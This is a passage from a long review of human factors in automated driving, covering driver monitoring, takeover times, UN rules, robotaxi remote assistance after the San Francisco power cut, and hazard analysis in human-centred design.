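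Another approach is to give the driver something to do. IIHS marks a system down if it switches off lane centring whenever the driver steers a little, because that discourages people from steering at all. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose lane centring stayed on while they steered were less inclined to take their hands off the wheel. This fits Abbink's case for shared control. But the survey recorded what people said they would do, and the owners had chosen different brands of car, so the steering design may not explain the difference.

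### The Autopilot recall and the sleeping drivers

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all its cars on American roads, for a software update that added warnings to Autopilot. According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, the regulator later found that parts of the update were optional and that drivers could reverse them. Drivers who find a safeguard inconvenient are probably the most likely to turn it off, and they include the people it was meant to restrain.

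Nearly three years later, NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, cited the videos in a September letter to the US transport secretary. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, in poor visibility, or with the driver in sunglasses or a hat. Tesla has said that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require fully attentive drivers.

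The videos can't show how common sleeping is. People film unusual events, some clips may be staged, and nobody knows how many hours of normal driving there are for each clip. Drivers also fall asleep in ordinary cars, but an ordinary car soon leaves its lane, and an automated one may carry a sleeping driver safely for miles. If the videos are genuine, though, they reveal a basic failure. A Level 2 car that keeps driving while its driver sleeps lacks the supervision its safety depends on, and closed eyes are easier to detect than a wandering mind.

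Outsiders cannot easily check how well the safeguards work. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. A company may have good reasons to protect its software but could still publish how often its monitoring fails to detect a sleeping or distracted driver in tests.

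### From touching the wheel to understanding the road

A Level 3 car lets the driver stop supervising, so they don't have to stay vigilant, but they do have to return to the task after a takeover request. They must look up, put down whatever they are holding, find the wheel and pedals, work out what is happening and choose what to do.

Researchers have often measured only part of a takeover. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found that they used "takeover" inconsistently. In one influential scheme, the reaction ends when the driver first steers or brakes. In another, from SAE International, the driver's response begins with a hand on the wheel or a foot on a pedal and ends only when manual driving is stable. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds has reacted quickly by some measures, but may not have checked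 a mirror.

An international standard that Maggi and colleagues describe divides the available time more usefully:

time budget = takeover time + intervention time + time to spare

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering, braking or button press. Intervention time is how long the driver then needs to deal with the situation. Suppose a car gives ten seconds' notice that roadworks will close its lane. A driver who starts steering after three seconds and needs five more to find a gap and change lanes has two seconds to spare. An equally skilled driver who has to put down a laptop first, and so starts steering after six seconds, finishes the same lane change one second too late.

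The largest summary of the evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reports its main findings. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the request to take over combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Designers can apply the findings on devices and signals by putting films and messages on a built-in screen, which the car can blank, and by using more than one kind of signal. The effect of urgency is not a reason to delay the warning, because a driver who reacts quickly in an emergency may have had no time to look around first.

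Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that in later experiments on real roads, drivers responded faster than in simulators and got faster with practice. But an on-road study by Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover request before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. This suggests that drivers take much longer to regain their attention than to put their hands on the wheel. It doesn't mean they drove dangerously for 15 seconds, since some may have been checking mirrors or the dashboard. A normal pattern of glances also doesn't prove that a driver has understood the scene.

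### What the UN rules require

Seconds matter more as speed rises:

| Time after the request | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50 m | 108 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 seconds | 250 m | 542 m |

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, on roads with controlled access and a barrier between the two directions of traffic, such as motorways. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that a 2022 amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves during an emergency stop. Such a car can try to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in front of fast traffic.

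Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to drive. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head or body movement, in the previous 30 seconds. The driver may look away from the road but may not sleep. The car keeps driving after it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

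The regulation normally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared. If a car at 130 km/h warns the driver for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate, it travels 361 metres during the warning and 163 metres while braking, a total of 524 metres. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres.

Ten seconds' notice is feasible when the limit is predictable, as with a tunnel or a motorway exit on the map, but much harder to give when something unexpected appears. At 130 km/h, the car would have to recognise a stopped lorry from 361 metres away to give that much notice. If it recognises the lorry at 200 metres, the driver has 5.5 seconds, including the time needed to brake or change lanes. A Level 3 car therefore has to handle sudden hazards itself and rely on the driver mainly for predictable limits. Because drivers needed 15 seconds for their gaze to recover, a car should give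 more than the ten-second minimum when it can.

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, make its warnings more insistent if not, and bring itself to a controlled stop if the driver remains unresponsive. Because the driver remains responsible throughout, the regulation has no equivalent of the ten seconds a Level 3 driver has to return to the task. The European Union separately requires new cars to warn drowsy drivers, and has been phasing in a requirement to warn distracted ones.

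TNO's Souman says that legislation on driver monitoring often lacks specific requirements, so national authorities have to decide what counts as adequate. Two cars with approved monitoring could differ widely in how often they miss a sleeping driver. A regulator could reduce that variation by setting a maximum miss rate, tested in low sun and with drivers of different sizes, including some wearing sunglasses.

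### What driving examiners looked for

A licensing authority also has to decide what counts as competent use of a Level 3 car. The Dutch authority, CBR, took part in a study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues that put professional driving assessors, who train future driving examiners, in the role of the user. Ten assessors participated, and the researchers analysed the eight whose recordings were usable.

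Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel, with a live view of the road on a screen. The car appeared to have automated lane keeping, but a hidden professional driver in the front did all the driving. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. The assessors could switch the "automation" on in traffic jams below 60 km/h and were free to look away. An experimenter issued takeover requests for tunnels, roadworks, motorcycles and other difficulties, and sometimes at random. The assessors accepted by pressing two buttons on the wheel and said aloud what they were thinking.

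In sessions averaging 73 minutes, the assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take back control. Four of the urgent requests followed a non-urgent one that had gone unanswered, so there were 84 separate requests, or about one every seven minutes. The assessors also took back control 43 times without a request, often because the car left large gaps or drove too slowly and they wanted to let someone merge or avoid irritating other drivers.

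The drivers rarely stopped supervising, although the rules allowed them to. Most kept checking their mirrors, and when a request to take over came without an obvious cause, they looked for one. One thought a motorcyclist might have triggered it, and another guessed traffic lights. If the car displayed the reason, such as "tunnel ahead" or "camera blocked", drivers would not have to search for it and could tell whether to look for danger or just resume driving.

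From these observations, Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that an examiner should check whether a candidate:

- looks all around the car after a takeover request, before steering or braking;
- identifies the reason for the request, or at least looks for it;
- takes over voluntarily when the car's behaviour disrupts other traffic;
- confirms which mode the car is in and operates the controls reliably.

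The first criterion would stop candidates from counting a hand on the wheel as a completed takeover. It would need an exception for emergencies, because a driver who checks every mirror before braking for a stopped car may hit it.

The assessors set a high standard, but their behaviour poorly predicts what ordinary owners will do. One attributed the constant watching to occupational habit, and another admitted that most drivers would check their mirrors less. Thinking aloud probably also kept the assessors alert. They never actually steered or braked, so the study cannot show whether their takeovers would have been safe. The experimenters also differed in how often they issued requests. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the main themes in the transcripts. Other models produced broadly similar themes, but no human researcher coded the transcripts independently.

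An exam based on these criteria would still miss the main problem in the field studies, which is that the Tesla and Volvo drivers changed their habits over weeks, in private. A Dutch driving test lasts about half an hour and could include only short periods of automation, with an examiner in the next seat. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore suggest that driver training should cover long periods of monotony. They also want candidates to prove that they can drive and supervise before they are allowed to look away, much as pilots must master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots.

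## Overseeing driverless vehicles from outside

Robotaxi passengers aren't expected to take over, so when the software can't resolve a situation, human help usually has to come from outside the vehicle. In *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) argue that when people disappear from driving seats, we should look for where else in the system they are working. They cite an estimate that keeping an "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours takes 168 people. Robotaxis need far fewer workers, but the public knew little about those workers until American legislators began asking about them in 2026.

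### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

In remote monitoring, staff watch a vehicle or a fleet for signs of trouble. In remote assistance, they provide information the software requests or suggest a path, while the software still controls the steering and brakes. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a radio link.

Transmission delay matters most in remote driving, because the driver is reacting to a scene that has already changed. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 9 metres in that time at 110 km/h, but only 1.3 metres at 16 km/h (10 mph). No comparable threshold exists for remote assistance.

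Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies in February 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless lorry company Aurora that its staff can only advise and that the lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Five other companies described similar limits. Only Tesla lets staff drive its robotaxis remotely, and only as a last resort. Staff can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

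Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the companies overemphasize these labels. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. An assistant who never operates the brakes can still cause a crash by giving the wrong answer.

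### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter to Markey describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls where passengers are getting in and out:

1. The software recognises that the situation is unusual and brings the car to a safe stop.
2. The car sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a proposed plan.
3. An agent looks at the view from the car's outside cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another. The agent might propose two lane changes to get round a blocked area.
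4. The software checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if the path is clear.
5. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's process differs in two ways. Its cars often ask for confirmation when they could proceed anyway, and most requests are resolved before an agent replies. Waymo also assigns each request to any free agent with the right certification, who then returns to a shared pool. In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a path round an obstacle, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

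When a driverless car asks a remote human for help, its behaviour while it waits is as important as the answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, argues that a Level 4 car should keep moving safely or reach a safe state without help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car is relying on a person for its fallback.

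### What the companies disclosed

The seven companies gave Markey's office some details of where their staff work and how long signals take to travel:

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
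| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half of its agents were in the Philippines and held Philippine rather than American driving licences. Markey's office calls this an unnecessary safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules and keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, in the United States.

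Using remote assistance agents abroad adds a tenth of a second of delay, which makes little difference. Waymo says the average request takes "a matter of seconds" from question to answer, and a round trip to the Philippines takes only about half a second of that. Agents' knowledge of American roads is a more reasonable concern, but a licence does not prevent mistakes. According to the NTSB, the agent who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals was in Michigan.

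All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo said the rate per mile had fallen materially, but gave no figure. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 6% of its remote interactions, down from about 90% in 2022. This shows that the software got better at handling these obstacles compared with other tasks, but not whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

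Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on how much human help its cars receive. With seventy agents on duty at all times, the company has 11,760 hours of their work a week. It was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week, so even if every agent had been busy every minute, the average would have been less than two minutes of help per ride. The true figure is probably much lower, since the agents also check whether cars are clean, and there must be enough of them to handle busy periods. Waymo's robotaxis are clearly not secretly driven from an office, but a few rides could still have needed a great deal of help.

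Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead people, because the software resolves most of them itself. The objection is fair, but the company could publish how often a car could not continue without an answer and how long it waited. California's Public Utilities Commission already collects similar data on "stoppage events", which it defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo normally claims its figures are confidential.

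### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 vehicles on the road, each asking for help once every two hours, and that each request occupies an assistant for two minutes. These numbers are invented. The fleet makes 500 requests an hour, which take 1,000 minutes of work:

assistants busy on average = 500 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 17

A company that employed exactly 17 assistants would have long queues, because requests arrive at random and time lost in a quiet minute cannot be recovered in a busy one. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and variable handling times, gives these average waits:

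| Assistants on duty | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|
| 17 | 5.4 minutes |
| 20 | 12 seconds |
| 25 | About half a second |

Eight extra people almost eliminate the wait on an ordinary day, but they aren't enough if something affects many vehicles at once. If a tenth of the fleet requests help at the same moment, the company needs 100 assistants to answer them all immediately. With 25, the last of those vehicles waits about six minutes. Other vehicles keep making their usual requests, so the queue takes roughly a quarter of an hour to clear.

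Even that is optimistic, since it assumes a waiting car causes no further problems. Smith points out that stalled robotaxis can block one another, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. A system that treats every vehicle separately may first answer the car at the back of a jam, which still can't move.

A company can prepare for surges by keeping reserve staff, but it would have to pay people who are idle most of the time. It can also reduce demand. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. Better software reduces the number of routine requests, but a company that cuts its staff to match will have less capacity when an unusual event affects the whole fleet.

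### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small.

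In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how the backlog developed:

- From about noon, some signals were out, but the cars had no notable trouble.
- At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars sat at intersections while they waited.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to depots.

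Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as the number of stalled cars. Waymo notes that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, and that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

If a tenth of those 829 cars had requested help at once, they would have needed 83 agents. Waymo had about 70 on duty across all its cities when it answered Markey two months later. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. But the two are hard to separate, because engineers had programmed the cars to wait for confirmation. Asking a person to check is sensible when one car is uncertain, but it becomes a bottleneck when the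 same uncertainty affects hundreds of cars at once.

Besides the traffic jams, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The hotline was separate from the system the cars use to request help, so a company can have enough agents for its cars while firefighters still can't get through.

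Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure would pose different problems. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo manager said that the company could increase its remote staff to meet demand, but a colleague could not say how many people it had added for surges.

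### How remote help goes wrong

A queue forms only when cars request help, and it is more dangerous when a car needs help but doesn't request it. Koopman says in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that automated cars often fail to recognise when they are in a new situation. In May 2026, a Waymo near San Francisco drove through cones into a closed motorway lane and accelerated past workers. A passenger pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the motorway.

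Continuous monitoring might catch such a car, but staff watching dozens of screens would face the vigilance problem Bainbridge described. Software could instead use information from outside the driving system to flag signs of trouble, such as a car moving at speed in a closed lane or a passenger calling for help. Those alerts would be most useful if they didn't depend on the same assessment that had failed in the car.

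An agent also sees less than a driver would. Motional's agents cannot see or hear inside the cabin, and any remote view is limited to what the sensors capture and the network delivers. Someone standing at the kerb, by contrast, can follow a police officer's gaze or ask what is going on.

Companies say that the car will reject a remote agent's bad advice. This works well when the car's sensors provide an independent check, such as when a pedestrian steps into the path the agent suggested. But when the car requests help because its software is uncertain whether a flashing light means it must stop, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The car's veto therefore protects against collisions better than against misunderstandings of the law or of a human instruction.

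Agents may also approve proposals out of habit. Suppose an agent handles 30 requests an hour over an eight-hour shift, and one proposal in 500 is wrong. The agent would see a wrong proposal about once every two shifts, after hundreds of correct ones. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and the second measure rewards quick approval. No company has published its agents' error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problem is. Companies could measure it by mixing in recorded requests with known answers, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons to test baggage screeners.

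Tiredness makes both habits and mistakes more likely. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks away from their desks.

Some problems cannot be solved remotely. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and Waymo cars blocked junctions in the crowds. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and had a team ready to drive stuck cars by hand. Several cars still ran out of battery, so more remote agents could not have moved them, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic.

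### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a named person who can switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously.

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid white line. The vehicle must put itself into a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve it. If the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out, even if the supervisor has approved it. The vehicle must also reach a safe state by itself if the radio link fails. Whenever it has stopped in this way, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take any steps needed for road safety.

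This gives the authorities someone to hold responsible. The rules that followed in 2022 originally required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification, which is much harder to obtain than a driving licence. The United States, by contrast, has no federal standard for remote assistance.

The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Even a qualified person with clear duties can face 100 requests at once, and may then take the blame for a company's decision to hire too few people. Tennant and Stilgoe warn that operators inside automated systems often take the blame for errors. A staffing rule based on waiting times would put more responsibility on the company. For example, regulators could require that 99% of vehicles stopped in a live lane get an answer within 30 seconds, including during a simulated power cut.

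Since July 2026, California law has required driverless vehicle companies to staff a phone line that connects emergency services to a human within 30 seconds. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a federal bill that would also hold companies accountable for their hotlines and for training emergency crews. These measures address the 53-minute call, but not the cars' own queue.

### Keeping a human on board

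Some legislators would rather have a person in the vehicle. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human in driverless lorries weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a "human safety operator" in every automated vehicle.

Supporters of keeping a person on board can cite almost every failure in San Francisco. Someone on board could have driven through a dark junction without waiting for a remote agent, moved aside for an ambulance, and talked to the police, all without a network connection. Unions also want to protect drivers' jobs, a major theme of the public comments at San Francisco's hearing on the power cut. That is a legitimate political aim, but it has to be justified separately from safety.

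The main objection is cost. When it wrote to Markey, Waymo would have needed up to 3,000 people on duty instead of 70. If its cars crash less than human drivers do, a rule that makes rides too expensive could lead to more deaths by leaving more people to drive themselves. A human on board may also supervise poorly. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

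These arguments often treat the jobs of safety driver and attendant as one. A safety driver has to watch the road and catch the software's mistakes, which people do badly. An attendant would act only when the car has stopped, so attention would matter much less. An attendant would have been useful in the power cut, but could do little about a car that misjudges a situation at speed. A Zoox or a Cybercab has no ordinary controls, so an attendant would also need some other way to move it.

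A robotaxi company could get much of an attendant's benefit by stationing crews around the city who can reach a stopped car within a few minutes. The Fourth of July showed that those crews must be able to get through a crowd, perhaps on foot or by bicycle, and that cars need enough charge to sit in a jam. The case for an attendant is stronger for a lorry on a remote motorway, where the nearest crew may be an hour away and a stationary vehicle is a hazard to fast traffic.

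## Running a human-centred design process

A robotaxi's design affects both its passengers and the firefighter who has to get past it when it stalls. Human-centred design begins by finding out who the vehicle will affect and what they need to do, before engineers decide how it will behave. The usual procedure comes from ISO 9241-210, an international standard for interactive systems in general. Hentati, Jackson and Moldovan summarise the procedure in *Human-Centered Design approach for Connected, Cooperative, and Automated Mobility* as an early and continuous focus on users, repeated design cycles, collaboration between disciplines and systematic evaluation.

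### One turn of the cycle

The cycle has four steps, which a team repeats until the design meets its requirements. A team building a Level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane on motorways might apply them like this:

| Step | What the team produces | Who takes part | When the step is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the context of use | Descriptions of the users, tasks and roads, and a list of assumptions about how people will behave | Drivers, passengers, other road users, rescue crews | Each assumption has evidence behind it or a plan to test it |
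| State requirements | Measurable limits, such as how soon a driver must learn that the steering assistance has stopped | Drivers, human-factors specialists, safety engineers | Every requirement has a test and a pass mark |
| Design | Sketches, then mock-ups, then working prototypes | Designers, software engineers, drivers who try early versions | The prototype is complete enough to test |
| Evaluate | Test results and a list of faults | Drivers who had no part in the design, including old and inexperienced ones | The design passes, or the team knows which step to go back to |

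For a robotaxi, the participants would be passengers, pedestrians and remote staff instead of drivers.

The list of assumptions is easy to neglect. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, cite analyses suggesting that crashes blamed on human error may stem from designers' wrong assumptions about people. For example, Tesla's Autopilot needs a driver who stays vigilant while the car does most of the driving, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether research supports expecting this of an average person. The field studies of Tesla and Volvo drivers suggest that it does not. Another assumption is that drivers know what their car can do. Someone driving an unfamiliar rental car may rely on an automated feature that only their own car has.

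A team has to study the context of use again once it has a prototype, because a new system changes the task. Watching people drive ordinary cars won't show what they do when the car steers itself.

Requirements are difficult because they have to be testable. Hentati and colleagues build on 60 published guidelines for driving automation, but many of these are too vague to test. Under one guideline, a car should communicate changes in its state "timely and effectively". The researchers who compiled the guidelines showed how to make this measurable by setting a time limit. If a lane-keeping system stops detecting the lane markings, it must notify the driver within 0.5 seconds that it has gone into standby. At 110 km/h, a car travels 15 metres in that time.

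Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, propose a general route from principle to requirement. HCAI stands for human-centred artificial intelligence. Their framework has five parts:

- a hierarchy of requirements;
- a catalogue of methods;
- a process that continues after release, when the team monitors how the system behaves;
- a plan for collaboration between disciplines;
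- three scales of design, from one person with one machine up to the surrounding society.

The hierarchy starts with broad goals, followed by eight principles, guidelines for a particular field, and measurable product requirements. In a car, the principle of transparency might lead to a guideline that the driver should always know who is steering, and then to the half-second limit.

Another of the eight principles is human control, and Xu and colleagues want people to lead especially in critical situations. De Winter, however, estimated that emergency steering would lead to more collisions when the driver shared the wheel than when the automation steered alone. A team that treats human control as settled can't learn from its own tests that the driver should stay out of some manoeuvres.

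*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a full design cycle for a remote operator's interface. The researchers interviewed experts about how remote driving and remote assistance work, and had them rate the importance of each piece of information. They then built a clickable mock-up of the operator's screen and evaluated it in an online study. They relied on experts because few people do the job yet. A mock-up is cheap to build and can show whether operators find the right information, but not whether a tired operator will approve a bad plan.

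### What each kind of test can show

A team testing how drivers respond to automation has three main options before release:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | How many drivers respond to exactly the same dangerous failure | Behaviour that depends on real danger or the feel of a real car |
| Test track | How drivers handle real steering forces and vehicle motion | Effects of ordinary traffic, and habits that take weeks to form |
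| Wizard-of-Oz car | How people behave in a seemingly automated car on real roads | Responses to mistakes that software makes and a human driver does not |

In a Wizard-of-Oz car, such as the Renault that carried the Dutch driving assessors, a hidden driver stands in for the automation, so a team can try out a role for the user before writing the software. The company can then find out at little expense whether people keep reading when a simulated Level 3 car prompts them to take over.

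The hidden driver is also the method's weakness, because a good driver notices the cyclist that a sensor would miss and slows down smoothly. To imitate software, the driver has to follow a script that includes the software's hesitations and late braking, but no responsible team would script a dangerous error on a public road. The illusion also limits participants, who, like the Dutch assessors, never really steer or brake.

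The methods can produce different results. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Design guidelines for acceptable, transparent, and safe AVs in urban environments*, warn that most research on drivers' mental states comes from simulators, whose findings don't always match what happens on the road. One of the researchers in their project therefore studied drivers on a test track. Drivers take over faster on real roads, so a time limit based on simulator results may be cautious. But studies could underestimate distraction if people look away from the road less when researchers are watching than on their own commute.

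Later, the company can test the real software on public roads with a safety driver, but a falling number of interventions is hard to interpret. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that engineers fix the hazards safety drivers notice most easily, while drivers get used to not being needed. Fewer interventions may therefore mean that the car has improved, that the driver is missing more hazards, or both.

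### When each side thinks the other is steering

Tests only cover the situations a team thinks of, and some hazards of shared driving occur when every component works as designed. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, adapts an established method of hazard analysis to find them. The method has four steps:

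1. List the driving tasks and record who does each one, who monitors it and who keeps it safe.
2. Identify the actions, such as steering, that both the driver and the automation can influence.
3. Ask how each action could be unsafe: missing, unwanted, badly timed, or wrong in duration.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action, including what the driver might misunderstand, and write requirements to prevent it.

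Monkhouse applies this to Alfa Romeo's Highway Assist System, a Level 2 feature. The car maintains its speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane. The driver is mainly responsible for avoiding obstacles and moving over when a lane closes. Lane keeping and both of the driver's tasks can require steering, so the driver and the car may misinterpret each other's steering inputs.

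In one scenario, the driver sees an object far ahead and then feels the wheel move. The driver assumes that the car has detected the object too and is steering round it, but the car is only centring itself in the lane. In another, the driver moves the wheel by accident. The car registers this as an override and switches its steering off, but the driver thinks it is still on, so nobody is steering.

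#### From cause to requirement

The second scenario occurs because the car can't distinguish an accidental movement from a deliberate one. In the Delft experiment by George and colleagues, a torque of only 0.2 N·m was enough to suspend the automation under traded control. A low threshold lets drivers take over easily, but they might also exceed it by shifting a hand on the steering wheel.

Monkhouse suggests two requirements. The first specifies how strong a steering input must be, and how long it must last, to cancel the assistance. The second is that the driver can always tell whether the car is controlling its position in the lane. A design team still has to set numbers for both. For example, it might decide that only an input above 2 N·m for at least 0.3 seconds will cancel the assistance, and that the car must signal the change within another 0.5 seconds.

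A calculation suggests that this isn't enough. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second once the assistance stops, it reaches the line in 1.6 seconds. The signal takes up to half a second, which leaves the driver as little as 1.1 seconds to notice it, understand it and steer. The Tesla volunteers usually responded to warnings within about three seconds, so some drivers would probably leave the lane before they responded.

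The team therefore has to revise the design. The car could reduce its steering assistance gradually, or resume it when the driver's torque disappears, as the Delft system did. But a driver who did mean to override the car may then find it still steering, or steering again too soon, so the revised design needs its own hazard analysis.

#### From requirement to test

A simulator is the safest place to test whether drivers notice that the assistance has switched off. Each participant drives with the assistance on for half an hour, and then the researchers cancel it to simulate an accidental knock of the wheel. They measure how long the driver takes to steer and whether the car leaves its lane. They then pause the simulation and ask the driver who was steering. The share of drivers who answer incorrectly is the mode confusion rate.

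This test works properly only once per person, because the question reveals what the researchers are looking for. That makes large samples expensive. If 30 drivers take the test and none is confused, the true rate of confusion could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 drivers, none of them confused. A small study can therefore find common faults but can't prove that a fault is rare.

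Next, drivers on a test track should steer round a soft obstacle with the assistance on, to check that a threshold high enough to filter out accidental inputs doesn't obstruct a real swerve. Long drives on ordinary roads would then show how often the assistance cancels by accident. The results can serve as evidence in the system's safety case.

Monkhouse tried the method on several existing features, and engineers at the automated vehicle company Oxbotica helped apply it to a highly automated feature. In the thesis, Monkhouse calls the result a proof of concept and says practitioners still need to test it in product development. A company working to a release deadline may find it hard to repeat the analysis after every significant software change.

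### Human-factors work in short cycles

Carmakers used to do much of their human-factors research first and put the results into a detailed specification. Many now use agile development, in which small teams build and test working versions in cycles of a few weeks and let the requirements change as they learn. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have studied how this shift affects human-factors work.

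Pir Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman (2023), in *Human factors in developing automated vehicles*, interviewed ten specialists and engineers from five Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars and Volvo Trucks, and two academic experts. Many interviewees liked agile development. Frequent working versions give people something to try, and a team can correct a bad idea before building much on it. Agile teams and human-factors specialists also care more about how a product works in use than about whether it matches a document.

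But agile development can leave it unclear where human-factors knowledge fits in. Agile teams dislike detailed requirements and prefer to find things out for themselves, yet many lack the training to run experiments with people. One specialist had seen colleagues spend three person-years on things they never tested with people, then claim they had no time for testing. Teams that work on small pieces can also stop considering the car as a whole. If they discard old studies once a feature works, nobody later knows why it works that way.

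*Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) uses the ten industry interviews to describe everyday practice. Most interviewees said that human-factors specialists rarely or never spoke directly with the engineers who develop the automation. Companies applied human-factors expertise mainly to screens and controls, and only a few interviewees mentioned running experiments, usually for new functions. One company had tried putting an interface expert in every team but did not have enough experts.

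#### Where to put the experts

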